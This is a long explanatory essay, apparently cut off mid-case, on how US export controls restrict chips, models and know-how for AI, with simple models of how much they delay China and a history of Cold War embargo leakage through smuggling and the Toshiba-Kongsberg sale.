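# Export controls on AI data, algorithms and computing power: whether they slow a rival, and why they leak

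## The three inputs to AI and the rules that restrict them

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government license. States have long controlled exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from the most advanced means of building artificial intelligence (AI). The rules cover the chips that train and run AI systems, the machines that make those chips, and lately some of the finished systems. Their purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), is to keep the American lead in chips, computing and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities.

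A country needs data, algorithms and computing power to build AI. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of technology and security who later joined the Biden administration, called these the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. He summarised modern AI by writing that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The data are examples, such as text, pictures, recordings and measurements. An algorithm is a procedure, and here the word covers both the design of a model and the method for adjusting it. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic, and specialised chips supply nearly all of it.

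Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator built by the American company OpenAI. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed a model with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI's computers repeated this for days. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

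Running a trained model, called inference, means calculating an output from a new input without changing the model's weights. The Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* gives the example of a voice assistant that converts a spoken request into code and picks the most likely match among the song titles in its database. A single use takes very little compute compared with training, but a service with millions of users needs large numbers of chips around the clock. A chip shortage therefore limits both the size of the models a country can train and the number of people it can serve.

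The physical differences between the three inputs matter a great deal for export control. A chip has to be shipped across a border, and very few firms can make a good one. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the industry depends on a handful of suppliers for some production steps, in countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A dataset is easier to move because anyone with access can copy the file at almost no cost. A method can spread through a published paper, a few hundred lines of code, or an engineer who changes jobs.

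Two facts complicate this picture. Trained weights are also a file, but one that contains the result of all the compute used to make it. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, that a thief who has the weights no longer needs the chips that produced them. Heim also pointed out that a chip, unlike a missile, is useful to someone who never touches it. A company in one country can log in to a data center in another and train its model there.

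### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls on dual-use goods. Its present authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Its basic instrument is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items with technical descriptions. Advanced AI chips have the entry number 3A090. To decide which chips belong there BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, write as

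TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

A chip's score is 2 × MAC_TOPS × b, where MAC_TOPS is its peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers involved. The factor 2 counts the two operations in each step. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, rates its A100 at 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers. The A100 therefore scores 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, a little above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS chose in 2022. A designer who knows the formula can keep a chip just below the threshold, and Nvidia has done so more than once.

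An exporter who wants to ship a listed item to a restricted destination applies for a license. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and has 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the President. The review policy matters as much as the list, because BIS can open or close a market by changing the policy without changing the list. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the license unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overturn the presumption. Case-by-case review starts with no such presumption.

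Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and persons that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a license to supply them even with many items that others may buy freely. Because the list works by name, a company can sometimes escape the controls. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with an "Affiliates Rule", which extended the controls to firms at least half owned by listed companies. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported in *BIS Issues One Year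 Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to an item made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or made the item in a plant whose major equipment is a product of American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American technology. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to Huawei, requiring a license from any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. In 2022 it wrote new versions for advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China, and in 2024 it added chipmaking machines and a type of fast memory, which brought South Korean manufacturers under the rule.

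Export controls also cover know-how shared inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who holds a foreign passport, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country of nationality. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists the exceptions. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign. The rule also exempts "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and research that uses only public information. A good deal of AI research falls under that exemption. The October 2022 rule added a control on Americans themselves, who need a license for activities that could help produce advanced chips for military programs, even when they cannot find out what the chips are for.

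### The rules since 2022

Nearly all the measures below concern compute. Separate laws govern most flows of data, and few rules touch algorithms at all.

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, of supercomputer parts and of the machines that make advanced chips. A chip falls under the rule if it scores at least 4,800 TPP and also exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
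- October 2023: BIS closes the gap through which Nvidia had sold China the A800 and H800, near-copies of its best chips with slower links between chips. The revised rule also takes account of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, along with more types of chipmaking machine. It puts 140 more companies on the Entity List.
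- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world with three tiers of countries.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 to China after all, and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds.
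- January 2026: BIS moves the far stronger H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires an American laboratory to test the chips before they leave.
- June 2026: A Commerce Department letter requires the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before it gives any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.
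- November 2026: BIS requires a license for advanced chips bound for data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these, although BIS never enforced its tiers. Its main purpose was to stop China from obtaining chips and compute through third countries. The top tier held the United States and 18 close partners, which could buy without a license. The bottom tier held China, Russia, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes, with a presumption of denial. Most of the world was in the middle tier. Heim, on ChinaTalk, described three ways for a company from the top tier to send chips to a middle-tier country. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents (a unit that converts mixed chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance), needed little more than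 a notification. Larger orders needed a license and counted against a national ceiling of roughly 50,000. To build beyond the ceiling, a company could become a "verified end user", which meant accepting security standards, twice-yearly counts of its chips and possible inspections. An American or French cloud company could get one such approval for the whole middle tier, whereas a company from the United Arab Emirates would have needed a separate one for each country.

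The same rule created the first control on model weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, except those whose developers had published the weights. Heim said no public model had exceeded that threshold at the time.

Industry and several allied governments protested, and after May 2025 the rule remained in the regulations but had no effect. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, in the rule on overseas data centers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An older requirement is still in force. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. BIS had to remind exporters of this in May 2026, according to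 Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the strongest Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the strongest one Nvidia could lawfully sell to China as the rules tightened and loosened. Under the 2022 thresholds, the B300 would be 3.54 times as powerful on paper, measured by TPP. Under the stricter thresholds in force in 2025, which left China with the H20, the ratio was 23.6. Approval of the H200 brought it back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800, which the 2022 rule had allowed. The gap was smaller per dollar spent, with the B300 offering 5.16 times the performance of the H20 and 2.57 times that of the H200.

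These ratios compare individual chips, based on what the law permits. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, if the seller has enough and there is enough electricity to run them. The calculation also relies on the unsafe assumptions that nobody evades the controls and that no supplier outside American control sells anything comparable.

China has its own export controls on materials where it is strong: gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and rare earth magnets, which go into motors and many other products. Beijing has used these controls as a bargaining tool. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement on American chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, China announced broader restrictions on rare earths and magnets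 on 9 October 2025, then suspended them after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, in the same truce that put the Affiliates Rule on hold. The American rules are therefore partly a security policy and partly something to bargain with in trade talks, which helps explain why they have changed direction so often.

The aim of the rules is also not entirely clear. In September 2022 the US National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with that goal. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the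 conditions under which it develops. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that leadership in compute gives the United States time, not safety. Gaining time is a more modest aim than Sullivan's, and it can be tested by measuring whether the rules slow China's AI, and by how much.

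## What it means to slow a rival

A government that restricts exports to a rival may have any of four aims. It may want to deny the rival a capability. It may want the rival to get the capability later than it would have without the restriction. It may care mainly about its own lead, the time between when it reaches a level of AI and when the rival does. Or it may accept that the rival will have good models and try to limit how widely the rival can deploy them, since every running copy of a model occupies chips.

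Delay and lead are both measured in months, and people often confuse them. A delay is the difference between what the rival did and what it would have done without the control, and nobody can observe the second part. A lead is the gap between two countries, which researchers can estimate from test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That figure reflects the controls and every other difference between the two countries. A lead can also shrink while a control is working, if the leader slows down.

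Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, released highly capable models in 2025 with the controls in force, and they became popular around the world, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) points out. Yet in November 2026 Alibaba said that growth in its cloud business would slow over the coming year and return to its old pace only in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), attributes the slowdown to the American restrictions. On that account, the controls did not keep Alibaba from building good models, but they do limit how many customers it can serve. Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, reported a delay in the strict sense that same month, saying that its next model would be late.

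Much of the disagreement about whether controls work arises because people judge them against different aims. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, claims that good controls "delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI" (FDD, 2025). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from releasing a strong model cheaply, but grants that they do limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Both claims can be true. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) raises a more awkward point for supporters, which is that a company can run a trained model on weaker chips if it has plenty of them. Capping the quality of each chip therefore does little to limit deployment unless the rival is also short of chips in total.

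### The case for controls in five premises

Whatever the aim, the case for restricting an input to AI rests on five premises.

1. The input limits progress. With less of it, the rival builds weaker models, builds them later, or runs fewer of them.
2. The restricting side controls the supply, alone or with allies who cooperate.
3. The restricting side can keep most of that supply from the rival, despite smuggling, resale and remote access.
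4. The rival cannot replace the input in time, whether with its own product, another country's product or a different method.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, which includes lost sales, retaliation and any boost to the rival's own industry.

The first four premises are matters of degree. A control can still work despite some smuggling and some home-made chips, and how much it can withstand can be calculated. But one strong premise does not make up for another that fails completely. If an input is essential but anyone can copy it freely, the first premise holds and the control still fails.

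Critics doubt different premises. Chatham House disputes the first, arguing that better algorithms and model designs increasingly substitute for raw computing power, and the third, because smuggling is reportedly widespread. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is more hopeful in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But it says the controls will succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale chip smuggling (the third premise) and keeps Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC from supplying a workable substitute (the fourth). Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of compute partly because of the controls and partly because they have little capital. That complicates the first premise, since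 being allowed to buy more chips does not help a lab that cannot afford them.

### A simple model of the lag

How much does a shortage of compute slow a country down? A rough answer needs only three numbers.

Developers can reach a given capability with less compute as their methods and data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore uses the idea of effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose that effective compute alone determines how capable a model is. The leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and its efficiency by a factor a, so its effective compute grows by g × a. The rival's compute and efficiency grow at the same rates, but the rival always has 1/R of the leader's compute. The rival will match the leader's present level when growth has made up the factor R. If that takes L years, then

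(g × a)<sup>L</sup> = R

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

lag = L = ln R / ln(g × a)

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute (R = 10), and each year compute grows fivefold (g = 5) and efficiency triples (a = 3), then effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The rival's lag is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

If a leak such as smuggling raises the rival's compute by half, R falls to 6.7 and the lag to about 8.4 months, which is less than two months shorter. By the same arithmetic, a tighter control that removes a third of the rival's original compute raises R to 15 and the lag to 12 months. Doubling the original lag would take a hundredfold gap in compute.

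| Leader's compute as a multiple of the rival's (R) | Lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Lag if it grows 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6.7 | 8.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 15 | 12.0 months | 8.3 months |
| 100 | 20.4 months | 14.1 months |

The lag stays constant as long as R does. The rival's effective compute also grows fifteenfold a year, so it reaches each level ten months after the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. An "access effect" brings existing capabilities within reach of smaller investors, while a "performance effect" lets the largest investor do more with the same budget. The largest investor has therefore moved further ahead by the time a smaller one reaches a given capability.

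The lag grows only if the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's grows. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the rival's fourfold, the illustrative lag would grow by about one month every year. A control on chipmaking machines could have this effect, unlike a one-time cut in the rival's stock of chips, because it limits how fast the rival can expand its own supply.

Most of a ten-month lag may also have causes other than export controls. If R would have been R₀ without the controls, they add ln(R/R₀) / ln(g × a) to the lag. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that sanctions raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%. For a company with a fixed budget, that multiplies R by 1.6 and adds about two months to the lag. The effect is larger if the controls also stop companies from buying chips they could afford.

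The illustrative growth rates are close to current ones. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by 2.5 times a year, and training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. If its growth slowed to that rate (g = 2.5), the lag would be nearly 14 months. The growth rate of efficiency is much less certain. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) are about three or four times a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is ten, with a range from 2 to 50. With R = 10 and g = 5, the lag would be 12 months at the low end of that range and five months at the high end.

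Faster progress shortens the rival's lag in time, but the gap in effective compute remains tenfold. A five-month lag during very fast progress can therefore be as large a gap as a one-year lag was before.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The model takes a single value of R, which can be estimated in several ways. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. The gap between companies is wider, with Anthropic alone spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. The gap between single sites is wider still. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest one known, in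 Tennessee, which makes R about 14. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, doubling R from seven to 14 lengthens the lag in the illustration only from about nine months to about 12. Since the national gap is narrower than the gap between companies or sites, a government could still shorten its lag by pooling the country's chips in one project, an objection that Parrack considers.

The weakest assumption is that both sides become more efficient at the same rate and from the same starting point. A follower can copy the leader or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines which of these methods help a lab with little compute more than a lab with a lot, since a method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Copying tends to help both about equally, because large labs also read small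 labs' papers and hire their researchers. Distillation does favor the smaller lab, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation made the rival's compute go three times as far, the illustrative lag would fall from ten months to about five, a far larger change than the one from smuggled chips above.

Other forces favour the leader. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Labs also use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so a lab with more chips can find improvements faster. Leading companies can also use more and better AI systems for AI research.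 Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that this gain was noticeable but not yet decisive, and that within a few years it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the copying explicitly. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because it would cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, Gan's stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, the stand-in for better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. These halvings are not equally severe, because slower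 growth leaves the follower's initial research speed unchanged. Cutting either research speed or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months. All these figures come from a scenario with assumed starting values. But large interventions produce modest changes in Gan's model, as they do in the simple formula, even though the two have quite different structures.

A country can be a year behind a rival in average AI capability and still level with it in the one skill that matters for a particular purpose. Estimates of a lag in months depend on scales that combine results from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 179 models and 38 tests to a single scale of this kind. The fit is good but uneven. For example, one of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than its overall score predicted, and several did worse on a test involving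 images.

### What a lead of months is worth

The fifth premise is that a lead of this size justifies the cost. Disagreement over it is mostly about the future of AI. *US export controls on AI and semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the core question as whether transformative AI will arrive within two or three years or take a decade or more.

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas sets out the case that a short lead could be decisive. He describes the controls as a means of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, because strategic planners believe the first country to do so will dominate for generations. If that is right, national totals of chips are a poor measure of success, since China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. Harithas thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000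 chips from modified, smuggled and domestic ones, but he expected this approach to fail later, when a single leading model would need millions. On this view a control can leak and still work, as long as it makes chips hard enough to get that improvised supplies eventually fall short. The weak point is the assumption that the first country to reach AGI can make its advantage permanent. A ten-month lead is decisive only if that is true, and Harithas reports the belief more than he argues for it.

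In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and so has a commercial interest, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028. It cites an estimate that tighter rules would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. In the simple model, that ratio gives a lead of less than 11 months, and a two-year lead would require a ratio of 225. The rest of the lead would have to come from differences in efficiency. Anthropic argues for such differences, because it proposes cutting off distillation and expects more compute to produce better algorithms, which the leader can use to pull further ahead. The upper half of its range therefore depends much more on that feedback than on the chips.

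The Brookings commentary, published in February 2026, takes the opposite view. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at all mental tasks, were imminent. But it argues that scaling has "hit a wall" and that language models are becoming commodities, which customers choose by price and convenience. On this view, a lead of a few months is worth little, and the controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

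The first half of that argument is now out of date. Epoch AI's index of leading models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. By December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the center of the American debate over technology controls.

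The commodity argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on progress stopping. For a company that wants software to answer customers' questions, last year's best model at a low price may be good enough, so a Chinese supplier ten months behind loses little. Chatham House adds that countries compete over how quickly they put AI to use. But being first matters for some uses, even without superintelligence. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A government that gets such a model several months ahead of its rival can repair its own software before the rival can search it for the same flaws.

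A lead can also give the leader room to slow down. Amodei wants developers to pace their work so that safety measures can keep up, and Parrack argues that the United States has room to do this because its real advantage is in compute rather than a few months of research. In Gan's scenario, a complete halt could last at most 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up. Parrack says one of the main objections to the plan is that export controls could fail during the slowdown.

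## Why restrictions leak, and what the Cold War showed

Every export control leaks to some degree, more because of trade than technology. A ban makes the restricted item scarce in the target country, so buyers there will pay more for it than buyers elsewhere. Smugglers enter the business as long as this premium exceeds their costs plus the penalty they expect to pay.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. A smuggler buys servers for $10 million and spends $1 million on front companies, false papers and freight. A buyer in the target country pays $14 million, a premium of 40%. If customs officers catch the shipment, the smuggler loses the $11 million and pays a fine of $10 million. With a 10% chance of that,

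expected profit = 0.9 × $3 million − 0.1 × $21 million = $0.6 million

Other smugglers would compete for this profit and push the premium down to about 33%, where it just covers the risk. The table repeats the calculation for stricter enforcement. It also converts the premium into a delay, using the previous section's simple lag model with effective compute growing fifteenfold a year. The buyer in the table has a fixed budget and no other source of chips.

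| Chance of detection | Break-even premium | Chips the buyer can afford, compared with no ban | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 75% | 1.3 months |
| 20% | 63% | 62% | 2.2 months |
| 30% | 100% | 50% | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 220% | 31% | 5.2 months |

A government that catches three shipments in ten would double the price and halve the number of chips the buyer can afford, even though most shipments would still arrive. A larger fine would also raise the price. At a 10% chance of detection, a $50 million fine would lift the premium to 78%.

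However, a fine deters smugglers only if they expect to pay it, and during the Cold War they often had little reason to. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined countries through which Western technology reached the Soviet Union. Many had no financially significant penalties, their enforcement agencies lacked money and skill, and some of their governments did not see the Soviet Union as a threat. Illegal re-export could also be very profitable.

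Diversion usually begins with a lawful sale. The manufacturer knows its customer and the customer knows the next buyer, but by the third or fourth sale the manufacturer doesn't know who has the goods. Customs officers were badly placed to find out, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 National Academies study. There were too few of them for the volume of trade, recognising mislabeled equipment took technical skill, and they were reluctant to open sealed shipments in customs-free zones without strong evidence. The panel put more hope in businesspeople, who notice when a new company makes no commercial sense.

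Rules also need thresholds, since a customs officer cannot enforce a ban on "advanced computers" without a definition. Sellers then design products to fall just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20, or lie about whether a product exceeds it. Buyers can also get around a threshold for single components by combining many that fall below it. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian computer scientists from shortly after the Cold War, illustrates this with the transputer, a British microprocessor with built-in links for joining many chips into one machine. Its makers had produced over a million, and a buyer could use ordinary software to combine several hundred. Tens or hundreds of such microprocessors fit in a suitcase. Custom parts were easier to control, because manufacturers made few of them and nothing else would fit in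 their place.

Restrictions also leak through allies. A country that makes a forbidden sale keeps all the profit but shares the damage to security with the others, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating. Restraint also costs some countries more than others. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study, put American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union in 1979 at $183 million, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold it in advanced machinery. The United States could give up its sales at little cost, but this would have little effect unless the others gave up theirs.

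Advance warning creates another leak. Governments usually debate or announce a rule before it takes effect, and buyers use the time to stock up. A stockpile runs out sooner when the buyer's needs are growing faster. An extra year's supply, bought at a company's current rate of use, lasts a full year if its needs stay flat, but covers only 40% of the next year's needs if they grow 2.5 times.

All of this applies to physical goods. Each smuggled machine serves only one buyer, so the smuggler risks being caught again with every delivery. A file can be copied for everyone who wants it. After the first leak there is no shortage to let smugglers charge a premium, but catching later couriers also achieves nothing because the file is already available.

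### Why a leaky rule can still bind

Besides affecting price and volume, export controls make a diverted machine worth less to its owner than the same machine bought openly, because it comes without a warranty, a supply of spare parts or repairs by the manufacturer's engineers. A clever technician may be able to keep a single laboratory computer running without that support. But a factory or large computer center needs every part of a complicated installation to keep working, so the lack of service can be a bigger problem than the price.

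Owning a product also does not teach the owner how to make it. In the 1987 study, the National Academies pointed out that American companies needed much time and care to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the equipment and the process. The panel concluded that losing a few units of most products would have little military significance.

In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave the West internal papers on the Soviet effort to acquire its technology, a rare view from the buyer's side. According to the papers, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests from the industrial ministries between 1976 and 1980, about half the total. Some 70% of the items they obtained in the West were export-controlled. Soviet officials calculated that the two ministries with the largest savings, one for aviation and one for armor and electro-optics, had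 saved research worth $800 million, or over 100,000 person-years of scientific work. These officials had a motive to exaggerate because they were reporting their own successes to their superiors. But even by their account, an organisation of tens of thousands of people failed to fully meet about half the requests.

The Western machines that did reach the Soviet Union often went to the wrong place. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk essay by Galeev and Sastry based partly on Soviet archives, describes ministries and intelligence services competing for the same machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer. The embargo caused part of the scarcity, and the Soviet system made it worse.

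### CoCom and the copying of IBM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated the embargo. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 and closed it in March 1994, and it eventually had 17 members. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, but no treaty bound them, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Some had legal power to control only goods, not technical data. Only the United States controlled re-exports.

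The United States had to bargain to hold CoCom together. By the 1970s the European members wanted to sell their computers in the East. The historian Frank Cain shows in *Computers and the Cold War* that the United States let Britain export its slower machines there, while strictly controlling sales of faster ones, to keep Britain committed to CoCom.

Soviet computing did not start out far behind. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the most detailed account from the period, records that Soviet engineers had the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe running in 1951, two years after the first British one. The Soviet Union fell behind over the next 15 years. Its planners thought of computers mainly as calculators for scientists and engineers, while American businesses found they could use them to keep records. IBM built over 14,000 machines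 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 machines in about 15 years, counting both its main scientific computer of the time and the transistorised successor. Goodman believed that the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

In the mid-1960s IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. The Soviet attempt at such a family, the Ural-10, was hard to program. Probably fewer than 1,000 were built, while IBM had built more than 35,000 of its machines by 1970. Moscow decided to copy the 360 and brought its East European allies into the project, called Ryad.

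The great attraction was software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars on programs for the 360, and a compatible machine could run them. CoCom could do almost nothing to keep the software from spreading, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world and much of the documentation was in the open literature. Several East European countries had also legally bought smaller 360s, which allowed them to take part in IBM's users' group. Goodman thought that a serious attempt to withhold the software would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

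The hardware was much harder to copy. The Ryad engineers designed their own circuits to carry out IBM's instructions rather than copy a machine part by part, which nobody had ever done with a major computer. Between 70 and 80 research and production enterprises took part. The first small model was back at the factory for redesign within two months of its initial production. American intelligence analysts reported in the National Security Archive's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* that the project was at least three years behind schedule, though copying was meant to save time and money. Goodman judged that it took about as long as IBM had taken to develop the original. Most of the disk drives, printers and other attached equipment matched what IBM had sold in the mid-1960s. IBM had since moved on to the System/370, which the Soviet bloc began copying next.

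A country that copies the leader's products has to wait until the leader has made them. The National Academies suspected in 1987 that relying on dated Western equipment had maintained the Soviet lag or even widened it, particularly in computing.

The Soviet Union also obtained Western machines outright. The best-known supplier was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point reportedly controlled more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 his front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on its way east, but some got through. Soviet engineers wanted VAX machines to design microchips, so even a few were valuable.

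### Milling machines and the Bucy report

The most notorious sale of the period also involved a few machines used to make other equipment. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the Toshiba Corporation, through a small trading firm, Wako Koeki. The Soviet organisation wanted machines that could mill ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and so harder to track.

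King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine sold a Soviet customer four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. CoCom forbade the sale of machines with three or more independent axes, so the company told the Japanese trade ministry that these had two. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. Both governments approved. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg's employees restored the equipment to the forbidden standard once it was in Leningrad. The customer also got a five-year service agreement. A second sale, of four smaller machines for $10.7 million, went through under the label "drilling machines".

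The intermediary Wako Koeki was fully aware of the deception, but C. Itoh, the large trading house that brokered the deal, apparently was not. Some Toshiba employees excused themselves by saying they believed other countries were breaking the rules too.

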